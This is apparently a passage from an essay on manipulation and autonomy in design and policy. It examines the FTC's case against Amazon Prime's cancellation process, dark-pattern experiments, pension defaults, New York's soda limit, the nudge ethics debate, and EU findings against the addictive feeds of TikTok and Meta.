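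The model also fits poorly with activities that involve no purchase. When Owen opened an account with his video app, he agreed to its terms, and one can ask whether he could understand them. The act also requires the app to disclose how it recommends videos. But he could read that explanation in full and still scroll for hours. The app does not have to provide any information about the next video, and he never has to decide whether to spend three hours watching. There is therefore no decision to assess under the model unless new rules, such as the proposed Digital Fairness Act, create a point at which he has to choose.

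## Amazon Prime's cancellation process: autonomy or economic harm

Someone who wants to cancel a subscription has the opposite problem to Owen's, because she has made a decision and the company is making it hard to act on. The best-documented example is Amazon Prime, which offers fast delivery and streamed films for $14.99 a month or $139 a year in the United States. In June 2023, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, sued Amazon over how people joined and left Prime.

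### One click in, six clicks out

The FTC's *Amended Complaint* (2023) describes several sign-up pages. Shoppers could not avoid one of them before checkout. It had a large orange button that read "Get FREE Two-Day Shipping". Clicking it started a free trial of Prime, even if the shopper then abandoned her basket, and the trial became a paid subscription unless she cancelled. To refuse, she had to click a blue link that read "No thanks, I do not want fast, free shipping". The price was in small print at the bottom. Another version pre-selected the delivery option that came with a trial, much as the airline ticked the insurance box.

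Amazon staff worried about accidental sign-ups. In 2018 they tested a button labelled "Start your 30-day FREE trial" and a link labelled just "No Thanks". Subscriptions fell, and managers dropped the changes. According to the FTC, Neil Lindsay, one of the executives it sued, told designers that people who had unknowingly joined Prime would see what a great programme it was and stay. The dean who had Beth brainwashed could likewise have said that she would see how great her new career was and stay in it.

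Amazon called the cancellation process "Iliad", after Homer's long poem about the Trojan War, and used it from 2016 until about April 2023. On a computer, it worked like this:

1. The subscriber found the Prime page in a menu, opened "Manage Membership" and clicked "End Membership". This did not end her membership but took her to another page.
2. That page invited her to look back at her "journey with Prime" and advertised films, music and deals. Clicking on any of them took her out of the process. To go on, she had to choose "Continue to Cancel".
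3. The next page offered other ways to pay, including discounts for some customers, and warned her about offers she would lose. She had to choose "Continue to Cancel" again.
4. The last page had five options. The fourth ended the membership when the current billing period ran out, and only the fifth, "End Now", ended it at once.

The FTC counted four pages, six clicks and fifteen options in Prime's cancellation process, compared with one or two clicks to join. On a phone, cancelling took at least eight clicks.

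According to Vice's *FTC Sues Amazon Over Tricking Users Into Signing Up for Prime*, leaked documents reportedly showed that cancellations fell by 14% after Amazon introduced the process. Some subscribers may have stayed because they liked the cheaper annual plan. A better measure is whether people who started to cancel but didn't finish went on to use Prime, since people who keep paying for something they don't use have probably not been persuaded of its value. The FTC alleged that some of them used no Prime services in the next thirty days, but the public version of the complaint redacts the percentage.

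### The settlement and the rules since

Amazon denied the allegations. Shortly before the trial, the judge ruled that it had broken the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act (ROSCA), a 2010 law on online subscriptions, by collecting billing details before disclosing all the terms. The parties settled on the fourth day of the trial, before a jury could decide whether the cancellation process was also illegal (Goodwin, *FTC Settles with Amazon Over Enrollment and Cancellation Processes for Prime Memberships*, 2025).

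Without admitting wrongdoing, Amazon agreed to pay a $1 billion penalty and set aside $1.5 billion for refunds. The FTC estimated that unwanted enrolment or obstructed cancellation had affected 35 million people. The $2.5 billion total is about five weeks of Prime fees, based on the complaint's figure of $25 billion a year. Fortune (2025) described the settlement as lenient.

Under the FTC's *Stipulated Order* (2025), Amazon must give shoppers a clear way to decline Prime and must mention Prime on the button that enrols them. People must be able to cancel through the same medium they used to join, and the process must not be "difficult, costly, confusing, or time consuming", though the order sets no maximum number of clicks.

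The order binds only Amazon. The FTC's 2024 "click to cancel" rule would have required a simple way to cancel any automatically renewing subscription, but a federal appeals court struck it down on procedural grounds in July 2025, according to Kelley Drye's *FTC Relaunches Negative Option Rulemaking with New Questions, New Branding*. The ruling revived the original 1973 rule, which covers little more than product-of-the-month clubs. ROSCA still applies to online subscriptions.

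In March 2026 the FTC started again with a public consultation, citing more than 100,000 complaints in five years, as Orrick's *FTC requests feedback on potential amendments to negative option rule* (2026) reports. Comments closed on 13 April. The agency could propose a rule or take no further action, according to Covington's *FTC Launches New Rulemaking on the Negative Option Rule* (2026). Bode's *click to cancel* (2026) notes that New York City announced its own click-to-cancel rules in July. Any new federal rule will replace the design requirements in Amazon's order, so a weak rule could leave Amazon with lighter duties than it has now.

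### A decision already made

Carla has paid for Prime for a year. She adds up her deliveries, sees that she would have spent less without it, and decides to cancel. She gives up on the third page of the cancellation process and closes the tab.

Carla's case is hard for most theories of manipulation to explain. She began with the kind of considered decision that theorists of autonomy value, and Amazon did not give her any new desire. Susser and colleagues define manipulation as hidden influence, but Carla could see all the buttons and knew why they were there. Although the "End Membership" button was misleading, she discovered that a second after clicking it. On Christman's distinction, her complaint seems to concern freedom rather than autonomy, because Amazon made it harder for her to act. Amazon didn't coerce her either, since it made no threats and she could have left with a few more clicks.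 Brenncke lists friction as a violation of autonomy in its own right, but that doesn't settle what Carla has lost.

One possible answer is that the process does affect how Carla decides, because it makes her decide again. By the last page, a subscriber has seen "Remind Me Later" four times and an option to keep her membership three times. She must decline each time, and accepting once is enough to leave her subscribed. If Carla gives up against her better judgement, she has made a mistake in Noggle's sense, and the process has kept her subscribed by means of that mistake.

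This covers only some of the people who stay. A subscriber who learns from the discount page that she can pay less has a good reason to change her mind. Another might reasonably put off cancelling until the weekend because she has no time today. A third, who chooses "Remind Me Later" thinking she has cancelled, simply has a false belief.

Suppose Carla's brother tries to cancel Prime on a whim, without checking how often he uses it, and gives up on the same page she did. His complaint seems as good as hers, because it was up to each of them whether to keep subscribing. If obstruction were wrong because it wastes careful reflection, Amazon would have wronged Carla more. The autonomy at stake is the kind Feinberg treated as a right, a person's authority over her own life rather than her capacity to decide well. Amazon made that authority harder for Carla to use without impairing her capacity.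 The usual argument for regulation, that manipulative design impairs people's ability to make self-determined decisions, therefore misses what is most objectionable here.

It also matters for retention offers, which the FTC asked about in 2026, according to Steptoe's *FTC Reopens Negative Option Marketing Rulemaking, Seeks Comments by April 13, 2026*. A discount gives Carla a reason to stay, and a ban on such offers would stop her from hearing about a deal she might want. Making her click past the offer three times gives her no further reason. California's automatic renewal law sensibly lets a company show an offer online if a cancel button stays visible beside it.

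### How much design changes what people accept

The best-known experiments on dark patterns tested how people refuse a service, not how they cancel one, but the set-up was close to Carla's situation. In *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021) gave a privacy survey to a representative sample of nearly 2,000 Americans. At the end, the researchers told participants that they had been signed up for an identity theft protection service, which would be free for six months and then cost either $2.99 or $8.99 a month.

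The control group could accept or decline with one click. In the mild condition, the page recommended accepting and offered "Other options" in place of a plain refusal. People who chose "Other options" then had to state that they did not want to protect their data. People in the aggressive condition who kept refusing also had to sit through pages about identity theft, each with a countdown, and answer a confusingly worded final question.

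| Condition | Share who accepted |
|---|---|
| Control | 11.3% |
| Mild dark patterns | 25.8% |
| Aggressive dark patterns | 41.9% |

If the designs deterred no one who would otherwise have accepted, about a quarter of those who accepted in the aggressive condition would have done so anyway. The experiment does not reveal which people these were, but it does show that the design changed many decisions. A regulator could establish this without asking anyone about their reasons.

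The aggressive designs angered people and the mild ones did not, so a company worried about its reputation has a reason to avoid aggressive designs but little reason to avoid mild ones. Competition may therefore offer the least protection against mild designs, to which less educated participants were significantly more susceptible than well-educated participants.

When the researchers used dark patterns, the price made no detectable difference to how many people accepted, and a second experiment had the same result. This is the most interesting result for a theory of autonomy, because a higher price is a reason to refuse, and people who were deciding based on reasons should have refused more often. The six-month free period weakens this inference, though, because someone who plans to cancel before it ends has little reason to care about the price afterward.

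The second experiment also tested techniques separately. Hidden information, trick questions and obstruction worked especially well, but messages urging people to act immediately had no effect on purchases. So obstruction can work without the confusing question that accompanied it in the first study.

In a later study, *Can Consumers Protect Themselves Against Dark Patterns?*, which University of Chicago Law School's *Dark Patterns* describes, Kugler, Strahilevitz, Chetty and Mahapatra tested whether people can resist dark patterns when they try. They built the patterns into the privacy settings of a video-streaming site and asked participants to protect their privacy as much as possible. Obstruction and several other designs still got people to give up information, even when they understood the task. The participants had no money at stake and were pursuing the researchers' goal rather than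 their own, so Carla might have been more persistent. But the result counts against the assumption that anyone who really wants to refuse will manage it.

### Two legal grounds

That assumption matters in US law. Under the FTC Act, a practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh. In its complaint against Amazon, the FTC applied this test to charging people without their consent. For the cancellation process, it relied on ROSCA, which requires "simple mechanisms" for stopping recurring charges, whether or not anyone suffered an injury.

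The choice made the FTC's task easier. If it had challenged the process as unfair, the injury would have been clear enough, since $14.99 a month from many people is a lot of money, and the process's benefits would have been slight. Greenberg Traurig's *FTC Seeks Comment on Potential Updates to Negative Option Rule* reports that an FTC official has praised automatic renewal for saving customers trouble and preventing interruptions, but making cancellation difficult does neither. It would have been harder to show that people could not reasonably avoid the charge, because they could avoid it with six clicks. The experiments show that many people fail at such tasks, but somebody still has to decide how much persistence it is reasonable to expect. European judges face the same problem when they decide what to expect of the average consumer.

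California's privacy law instead defines a dark pattern as an interface with the substantial effect of "subverting or impairing user autonomy, decisionmaking, or choice". An agreement that a company obtains through one does not count as consent, and nobody has to prove a loss. *What Makes a Dark Pattern… Dark?* (2021), which compares definitions from 20 academic papers and from legislation, also treats harm to people's welfare and harm to their autonomy as separate reasons to object to a design. California's definition applies to privacy choices, such as agreeing to the use of data, so it does not govern Prime cancellations, but it can serve as a model of a law based on autonomy.

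The two approaches give different answers in several cases, if we apply California's wording beyond privacy.

| Case | Federal unfairness test | California's wording |
|---|---|---|
| Carla gives up and pays for months she doesn't use | Unfair if she could not reasonably have finished | Covered |
| Carla gives up, then saves more on delivery than Prime costs her | Doubtful, because she comes out ahead | Covered |
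| A free social network makes users click through twelve screens to leave | Doubtful, because they lose only time and can avoid further loss by finishing | Covered if the screens stop many people from leaving |
| A shop stores card numbers carelessly and thieves use them | Unfair | Not covered, because no interface impaired a choice |

The free social network is the clearest test. Losing ten minutes is trivial for one person, but the FTC has long held that a small harm to many people can be substantial. Ten minutes each from three million users comes to 500,000 hours, so a determined lawyer could bring the case within the unfairness test. But the users' main complaint is surely that they wanted to leave and are still members, and the test has trouble counting that as an injury unless it also causes them some other loss. California has already acted on a complaint of this kind. In 2025 its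 privacy agency fined Honda, partly because visitors to the company's website needed two steps to turn off advertising cookies and only one to turn them back on.

### Whether autonomy adds anything

A sceptic can say that the concept of autonomy was unnecessary in the Amazon case. Some buttons were deceptive, the charges cost people money, and ROSCA's requirement of simple cancellation doesn't mention autonomy. The word may be redundant even in California's definition of a dark pattern, which covers designs that impair autonomy, decision-making or choice. A design that impairs choice therefore qualifies whatever it does to autonomy, and it is hard to think of a cancellation process that would impair autonomy but neither decision-making nor choice.

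This is largely right about the wording of laws, but less convincing about financial loss. A $14.99 charge is the price of a purchase if Carla wants Prime, but an injury if she has tried to leave. Telling which it is requires knowing what she decided, as well as seeing her bank statement, so the economic test already relies on her authority to decide. The FTC's 1980 policy statement on unfairness comes close to this view. It explains that the agency normally leaves choices to consumers and steps in when a seller creates or exploits an obstacle to "the free exercise of consumer decisionmaking".

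A defender of a welfare-based theory can reply that what matters is whether Carla gets what she prefers, and that her decision is only good evidence of what that is. The two views lead to different conclusions when that evidence is misleading. Suppose she gives up on cancelling, moves to a village with no shops, and saves $200 on delivery over the next year. She is better off and may be glad she stayed a member. But Amazon kept her as a paying member after she had tried to leave, without knowing she would move.

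The settlement mostly compensates people for lost welfare rather than lost autonomy. Under the FTC order, people who joined through one of the disputed pages and used no more than three Prime benefits in any twelve-month period received up to $51 automatically. Others, including people who had tried and failed to cancel, could file a claim only if they had used no more than ten. Low use is a practical sign that someone did not want the service, and it is much easier to check than what 35 million people had intended. But the usage limits exclude a subscriber who tried and failed to cancel, then ordered something every week because she was paying anyway.

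## Automatic pension enrolment and the soda size limit: when the state steers choice

Governments also steer people with defaults and inconvenience. Since 2025, US law has required most new workplace pension plans to enrol employees who do nothing, much as the airline sold insurance to travellers who did nothing. In 2012, New York City tried to make large sodas inconvenient but not impossible to buy, roughly as Amazon did with cancelling Prime. Anyone who thinks these methods violate autonomy when companies use them has to explain why a government may use them, or accept that it may not.

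### What automatic enrolment does to saving

The 401(k) is an American workplace pension. An employee pays in part of her salary, and her employer often adds a matching contribution. Traditionally, she had to fill in a form to join. Under automatic enrolment, the employer starts taking contributions from her pay unless she opts out.

In 2001, Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea published the best-known study of the switch to automatic enrolment. A large American company had started enrolling new employees in its retirement plan automatically, at 3% of pay, without changing the plan's financial terms. Of the employees hired under the new system, 86% took part, compared with 49% of those hired in the year before it.

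However, most of the new participants stayed at 3% and in the company's default fund, a combination that hardly anyone chose on their own. Econlib's *Nudge and Stuck* (2011) quotes Madrian and Shea's own warning that automatic enrolment might lower total savings after only a few years. Presumably, some people who would eventually have signed up for 6% never got round to changing the 3%.

Newer research suggests the long-run effect is positive but small. In *Smaller than We Thought?* (2024), Choi, Laibson and colleagues studied nine firms that introduced automatic enrolment, automatic yearly increases in contributions, or both. They compared 62,430 employees hired in the year after the change with 55,937 hired in the year before. Automatic enrolment alone raised long-run saving by 0.6% of income, or $300 a year for someone who earns $50,000. The average effect across all nine firms was also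 0.6%, compared with the 2.6% they would have estimated using the methods of earlier studies.

Part of the gap disappears because employees who have to sign up themselves gradually do so and raise their contributions. Many workers also leave before they have earned the right to keep all of their employer's contributions, and people who leave a job cash out 42% of the money in their accounts. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that nine firms is a small sample, but they cite larger datasets that show similar losses.

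People who catch up without automatic enrolment seem to have wanted a pension all along, so the default only saved them some delay. Those who cash out may never have wanted one, or they may have lost their job and needed money for rent, and the account records don't show which.

### The sixteen-ounce limit

In September 2012, New York City's Board of Health voted to stop restaurants and other food service establishments from selling sugary drinks in cups larger than 16 fluid ounces (just under half a litre). The rule did not cover supermarkets and convenience stores, which a state agency regulates, or drinks that were more than half milk. Customers could still buy two cups. In the New York Court of Appeals' *Oral Argument Transcript* (2014), the city's lawyer opens by saying that the rule neither bans sugary drinks nor dictates how much people consume.

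A trial judge blocked the rule in March 2013, before it took effect. New York's highest court struck it down by four votes to two in *New York Statewide Coalition of Hispanic Chambers of Commerce v. New York* (2014). The court objected that an appointed board had made a choice that belonged to the elected City Council. It did not hold that the state may never protect people from their own habits with sugary drinks.

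Autonomy still mattered to this reasoning. The majority contrasted the soda limit, which would have restricted a daily pleasure for many people, with a rule that landlords must fit window guards in high-rise flats where children live. Window guards are directly related to safety, hardly restrict the people they protect, and rest on values that nearly everyone shares. The majority also thought that choosing inconvenience over a warning label or a ban was a decision about "the degree of autonomy a government permits its citizens to exercise". Judge Susan Read, dissenting, replied that the limit's opponents wanted the court to strike down an unpopular rule rather than an illegal one, and should have taken their complaint to elected politicians.

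### Better off, as judged by themselves

Thaler and Sunstein's libertarian paternalism steers people towards what is good for them but leaves them free to do something else. A pension default fits this description, but the soda limit fits it less well because it forbids sellers to offer one option, even though customers can get round the limit.

To keep officials from imposing their own tastes, Thaler and Sunstein proposed that nudges should make people better off "as judged by themselves". *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves* (Sunstein, 2017) compares a good nudge to a satnav, which is meant to find a better route than the driver would but lets the driver pick the destination. Such a nudge is paternalistic about means but not about ends.

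Sunstein distinguishes three kinds of nudge. In the first, people already have a clear preference. Edna, a professor, is keen to join her university's pension plan but has never got round to it, so she is glad when the university enrols her. In the second, people know they lack self-control. A smoker who wishes he could quit, for example, finally does so after seeing graphic pictures on the packet. In the third, which is the difficult kind, the nudge creates the preference. Mary's employer enrols her in a cheap health plan with limited cover, and she is content with it, but she would also have been content with an expensive plan with generous cover if that had been the default.

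Mary would judge herself better off under either default, so her employer cannot use the standard to choose between them. Sunstein agrees, and says the employer must then look directly at her welfare, or at what informed people pick when they have to choose. The standard still rules out plans that Mary would dislike once she had them. This safeguard is weak, because Beth, the philosopher whose values the dean secretly replaced, also liked her new life. Sunstein acknowledges that this is uncomfortable, and recalls the end of *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, where the hero has come to love Big Brother.

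Automatic enrolment probably combines more than one of these cases. Many employees are like Edna about whether to have a pension and like Mary about how much to put into it. The 3% default helped the first company's staff do something many of them wanted, but it also set their contribution rate, on which most of them had no view.

### Looking for a true preference

The economist Robert Sugden argues that the problem is more fundamental than cases like Mary's suggest. Sunstein describes a patient, Thomas, who agrees to an operation because his doctor emphasises what he stands to lose without it, and who is happy with his decision. Sugden replies that if Thomas then reads a website that emphasises the risks, he may wish he had refused. Thomas's judgement depends on how someone has just described the options, so it cannot settle how the doctor ought to describe them.

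An obvious answer is to rely on what Thomas would choose with full information, perfect attention and complete self-control. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, test this idea on Joe, who takes whichever of cake and fruit is displayed more prominently in a cafeteria. They imagine a SuperReasoner with Joe's tastes but none of his limitations. The SuperReasoner knows exactly how the cake would affect his health and how much he would enjoy it, but he may still not know which option is better overall. If so, he can take whichever is at the front without making a mistake, and removing Joe's errors would reveal no hidden preference for fruit.

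Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are plainly mistakes, such as paying more than necessary for identical electricity. Pension choices are less clear-cut. An employee who turns down matching contributions she could easily have earned is like the person who overpays for electricity. But an employee who would rather spend money at thirty than at seventy is more like Joe, and it is much harder to say that she is mistaken.

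Mario Rizzo and Glen Whitman make a similar point about patience in *Escaping Paternalism* (2020). Someone who plans in January to save but spends the money on payday has shown two conflicting preferences. Economists tend to treat the patient one as real and the other as a bias, but the conflict alone does not show which is mistaken. The economist Taha Choukhmane finds that automatic enrolment improves social welfare if the policymaker is more patient than the people enrolled or gives more weight to those on low incomes. Both are reasonable grounds for a policy, but neither comes from the employee's own judgement.

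Mark White goes further in *The Manipulation of Choice* (2013). He argues that people's interests are too varied and private for officials to know, so officials who design nudges substitute their own idea of what people should want, usually health and wealth. An employee who saves nothing for retirement may be paying off a credit card or supporting her mother. White's objection is strong where such reasons are common and the default ignores them. It is weaker against a policy for people like Edna, who have said what they want. It also does not show that a default of no pension fits employees' values any better.

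Defenders of Thaler and Sunstein can give up the psychologically dubious idea of a perfect reasoner trapped inside each of us. *The Econ within or the Econ above* argues that one can instead correct preferences by a standard of structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together. But a person who wavers between saving and spending can become consistent by settling on either, so someone still has to choose between them. The philosopher Daniel Hausman (2022), in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges*, likewise concludes that Thaler and Sunstein's standard conflicts with the finding that people have no stable ranking of their options.

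### Control over one's own choices

Hausman and Brynn Welch had raised a different objection in a 2010 essay, which Collins (2018) quotes at length in *Do nudges diminish autonomy?*. They define autonomy as the control people have over their own evaluations and deliberation. An employer that offers a voluntary pension gives its staff a new option. If it instead enrols them because it expects them not to react, it leaves their options almost unchanged but takes over part of the decision. The staff would lose some control even if the employer had guessed everyone's preferences correctly.

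Hausman and Welch think that covert steering can threaten liberty, in a broad sense, more than open compulsion does. They imagine that a government flashes the message "Brush your teeth!" during television programmes, too briefly for viewers to notice, and that the method works. They compare this with a law that punishes drivers who do not wear seat belts. A driver who buckles up to avoid a fine resents the law, but she knows about it and has decided to comply, whereas the viewer does not know why he is reaching for his toothbrush.

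A pension default is much more open than a subliminal message, because the employee normally gets a notice and the deduction appears on her payslip. For someone like Edna, it also carries out a decision she has already made, so it is hard to see what control she has lost. The objection applies better to colleagues who had not thought about pensions and, because of the default, did not have to. Hausman and Welch do not object to measures that make people think without pushing them in one direction, such as cooling-off periods or a form that every new employee must complete.

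Sarah Conly's *Against Autonomy* (2013) starts from the same facts about human weakness but argues that it is better to forbid harmful options openly, because nudges manipulate people and still let many of them harm themselves. Conly's coercive paternalism is also meant to serve people's own long-term ends. For Conly, such a law must work, have benefits that outweigh its drawbacks, and be the most efficient way to achieve its aim. Conly publicly defended the soda limit and would also make people save more.

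Coercion can be more respectful than a nudge in one way, because a law's requirements are explicit and people can argue about them, break them knowingly or vote out the politicians who passed them. The savings research also supports Conly's complaint that nudges achieve too little. Australia instead makes employers pay 12% of most workers' earnings into a pension, and workers cannot simply opt out.

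But openness does not restore the option a law removes. An Australian who would rather use the money to clear a high-interest debt has a reason the scheme mostly makes no allowance for, and she gains little from knowing who has overruled her. The man at Mill's bridge who understands the danger and wants to cross is in the same position if the official holds him back and explains why. Conly accepts this, arguing that people reason too badly about how to reach their goals for their choices to deserve so much deference. Someone who thinks people have authority over their own lives, and not only a claim to good results, will reject this.

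### The symmetry problem

Italy, Lithuania and Poland have introduced national automatic pension enrolment. EU law lets their citizens reclaim extra payments that a trader obtained through a pre-ticked box. In both cases a person pays because she did nothing. The symmetry problem is that if the trader's default violates her autonomy, the government's default seems to do so too.

Supporters of nudges often point out that an employer cannot avoid steering, since it has to treat workers who return no form in some way. The employer still needs to justify its default if it chose that default because workers are unlikely to resist. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example of a crowded subway car, a passenger can't help bumping into people but still may not shove a rival out of the door. If the unavoidability of steering were enough to excuse the employer, it would excuse the airline's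 box as well.

The state can also often ask people to choose instead of steering them. Gabriel Carroll and colleagues reported in 2009 that when one company required new employees to say yes or no to its pension, initial enrolment was 28 percentage points higher than under a standard opt-in form. This seriously weakens the claim that steering is necessary, because the company got much of the benefit of a default while leaving the decision to its employees. Requiring a choice does take people's time, and some of them would rather have a sensible default.

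A better answer is that the airline aims to raise revenue, while the pension default is supposed to benefit the person enrolled. Nys and Engelen (2022), in *Commercial Online Choice Architecture*, argue that the means of influence alone cannot make it manipulative. A yawn makes other people yawn without engaging their reason, and nobody calls that manipulation. It also matters whether someone is deliberately steering others, and to what end.

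Aims matter a great deal if the wrong is exploitation, since an employer that enrols Edna for her benefit takes no unfair advantage of her. They can also affect autonomy, because an employee who trusts the default has a good reason to follow it if someone competent chose it for her benefit. But if she never thinks about the default, it influences her just as much as one chosen for selfish reasons would, so good aims do not resolve Hausman and Welch's complaint about who is in control.

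Governments also have aims of their own. A contributor to Crooked Timber's *Nudge and Democracy* (2011) suggests that the state wants people to save so that the elderly do not die on street corners, and that it offers an opt-out for political cover, knowing few will use it. If so, automatic enrolment partly protects taxpayers, who would otherwise have to support people without savings. That may be a good reason for the policy, but it differs from making employees better off by their own standards.

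Ease of exit does not distinguish the state's pension default from the airline's pre-ticked box either. Unticking a box takes a second, while Choukhmane estimates that employees behave as if opting out of the pension default cost them about $250. The pension does give people more chances to leave, since the deduction recurs on every payslip and the US law gives workers a short period to take back their first contributions. Many employees do opt out of defaults of this kind. In 21 plans that Choi and colleagues examined, only 43% of employees accepted their first automatic increase in contributions, and 29% accepted the third.

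The soda limit does worse on this point. An employee who opts out of a pension usually has to do it only once. Someone who wants 32 ounces of cola has already made a decision, and the rule would have obstructed it every time, as Amazon obstructed Carla. The city could reply that the 32-ounce cup was itself the seller's choice architecture, and that people tend to drink what they are given. That would justify making a small cup the standard size, but not taking the large cup away from people who ask for it.

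### Authorised and open steering

Voters can find out about a government's defaults and replace the people who set them, an advantage that public policy has over the airline. Sunstein (2025), in *Manipulation-Free Nudging, 2*, argues that convincing ethical objections are less likely when a nudge has legitimate ends, is fully transparent and is open to public scrutiny, though some well-meant nudges are still manipulative. The US enrolment law has democratic authority because Congress passed it, but the majority in the New York Court of Appeals held that the soda limit lacked such authority.

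The advantage may be smaller in practice. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi, whose argument is discussed on Crooked Timber, think the real problem with nudging is weak democratic feedback. People who dislike a ban complain about it, but they can't complain about a default they haven't noticed, so officials may never learn that it was a bad one. *Individual Autonomy and Public Deliberation in Behavioral Public Policy* proposes letting small panels of citizens deliberate about such policies and the institutions behind them.

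Andreas Schmidt's *Power to Nudge* addresses the related worry that nudging gives governments uncontrolled power over citizens. It argues that transparency and democratic control can prevent this, and that public nudges can limit the power of companies, which steer people anyway and with far less oversight. This answers the objection from domination well, but it does less for the individual employee who never noticed the default, because a vote in Congress is not her own decision. Her autonomy suffers in much the same way as the inattentive traveller's. The state has to argue that its purpose and her later chances to leave justify that loss, and for pensions the argument is fairly convincing.

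If nudges worked only in secret, the state could not use them both openly and effectively. In *The Ethics of Nudge* (2008), an early philosophical response to Thaler and Sunstein, Bovens worried that nudges typically work better when people do not know about them. Experiments since then mostly suggest that disclosure does little to weaken their effect. In 2015, George Loewenstein and colleagues asked people to complete a hypothetical form about end-of-life care, with some answers already selected. The defaults still influenced people who were told about them. In a Dutch field experiment by Floor Kroese and colleagues, published in 2016, station kiosks sold more healthy food after moving it next to the till, whether or not a sign explained the purpose.

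It is reassuring that defaults can work without secrecy, but these results also mean that telling people about a default does not free them from its influence. Some participants may have kept the default because they took it as sensible advice, and others may simply not have bothered to change it. Only the first group had a reason for keeping it. The results may also not apply to pensions, since the medical choices were hypothetical and a snack matters much less than a pension.

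Most people say they approve of such policies. In a national survey Sunstein published in 2016, 80% of Americans supported the government encouraging automatic pension enrolment, and 71% supported requiring large employers to use it. He also reports that strong majorities in the United States, Australia and several European countries favour nudges towards healthy living. In his online survey of about 200 people, 70% agreed that they had some problem with self-control.

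Sugden doubts that this shows people want to be nudged themselves. They may put up with being nudged because they think nudges are good for other people. In one study, respondents approved of a nudge equally whether researchers described its effects on "people" or on "you", but another study found that the wording mattered. Sugden also points out that Sunstein's question about self-control nudged respondents by first telling them that many people believe they have a problem with it.

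Majority approval gives a government political support and makes a policy less likely to offend widely shared values. It doesn't show that the policy works or that a particular employee has consented. Approval from people who are already enrolled is even weaker evidence, because the default may have produced it, as it did for Mary. About one American in five did not support even government encouragement of automatic enrolment. They can still opt out of a pension if they remember to, whereas a New Yorker who opposed the soda limit would have had to buy a second cup to drink more than the limit.

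## Endless feeds and gambling self-exclusion: people who want to be restricted

Approving of a nudge in a survey commits a person to nothing, but some people go further and ask to be restricted. Gamblers join registers so that betting companies will turn them away, and phone owners install apps that lock their other apps at night. They have consented, so holding them to the restriction is not paternalistic. But the fact that many users want limits does not by itself justify a law that imposes limits on all of them.

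Leila and Owen each spend three hours a night on the same video app. Owen is content with his evenings, but Leila decides every night to stop at eleven, is still watching at one, and hates it, much like Frankfurt's unwilling addict. A law that helps her will usually affect him too.

### How a feed keeps people watching

Most web pages used to end, and a reader who wanted to see older posts had to click through to the next page. While doing so, she might notice the time. The designer Aza Raskin developed infinite scroll in 2006 to remove this step, and later publicly regretted it. New material loads before the reader reaches the bottom, so she never has to decide to continue.

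Autoplay starts another video when one ends, so she has to act to stop watching rather than to continue. It is a default like the airline's pre-ticked box, except that it takes her time instead of her money and applies again after every clip. Notifications bring back people who have already left. The recommender system makes the other features more effective by choosing each item based on what held the user's attention before.

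A feed can keep people swiping even if some of the clips are bad. Experiments by the psychologist B. F. Skinner and others showed that animals keep pressing a lever for a long time when it rewards them unpredictably. Critics often compare this to swiping through a feed, where the next clip may be the best of the night. The comparison is suggestive, but a regulator can't use it to work out how many minutes any one feature adds to the time people spend watching.

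Few studies have directly tested single features. In *An Experimental Study of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay on Watching Behaviors*, Schaffner and colleagues (2025) studied 76 American Netflix users and found that turning autoplay off reduced their daily viewing and shortened their sessions. The participants disagreed about whether autoplay did them more harm than good. Notifications may matter less than people assume. In *Beyond the Buzz*, Dekker and colleagues asked people to turn off their notifications and found no reduction in how long or how often they used their phones.

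### The cases against TikTok and Meta

Article 34 of the Digital Services Act requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the "systemic risks" of their design. Article 35 requires them to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against those risks. TikTok reports 135.9 million such users. In February 2026 the European Commission announced its preliminary view that TikTok had breached these duties through infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and personalised recommendations.

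According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), constantly "rewarding" users with new videos puts their brains into "autopilot mode" and may reduce self-control. The Commission also says TikTok's risk assessment disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it. It thinks the app's screen-time tools are ineffective because users can easily dismiss them, and its parental controls are weak because parents need time and skill to set them up. It wants TikTok to disable infinite scroll "over time", change its recommender system, and introduce effective breaks, including at night.

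Very similar findings against Meta followed in July. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026) calls for Meta to switch off autoplay and infinite scroll by default and to make recommendations "less engagement-oriented". It also criticises time limits that users can dismiss, including those that Instagram and Facebook turn on by default for teenagers.

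In November the Commission brought further preliminary findings against TikTok over "rabbit holes". The more a user watches videos about sadness or body image, for example, the more of them the feed recommends (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*). *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media* (Dittmer, 2026) cites Amnesty International tests in which a child's account went from a few sad videos to a stream of depressive ones in less than an hour. According to *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* (Martin, 2026), TikTok had identified some of these problems in its own risk assessments, but the Commission thought the company had neither analysed them properly nor set adequate safeguards.

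TikTok rejects all of this. According to Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, the company called the February findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" and promised to challenge them by every available means. It told the news service MLex that the November findings were also inaccurate and that it gives users "direct and intuitive control".

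None of these cases has reached a final decision. The European Commission's enforcement log, updated on 6 November 2026, lists only preliminary findings against both companies on addictive design. A final decision could bring a fine of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover. Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) predicts a decision in 2027 or later, because the case against X took about seventeen months to go from preliminary findings to a fine. It could come sooner, since the log shows that the same step took ten months for Temu and thirteen for AliExpress, but those cases did not depend on a new theory of how design harms people.

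A court may reject that theory. *Press-Release Governance* argues that the act does not define addictive design or mention infinite scroll or autoplay, so companies could not have foreseen that a general duty to reduce risks meant switching those features off. The act's preamble gave platforms some warning by referring to interface design that may stimulate "behavioural addictions", though it names no features. The Commission could have issued guidelines first, and its failure to do so may count against it. The Verfassungsblog post describes the findings as an opening offer in a negotiation. There is a precedent in TikTok Lite, a version of the app that rewarded users with points for watching videos and inviting friends. The Commission opened proceedings over it in 2024 and closed them within four months, when TikTok agreed to withdraw the rewards scheme from the EU.

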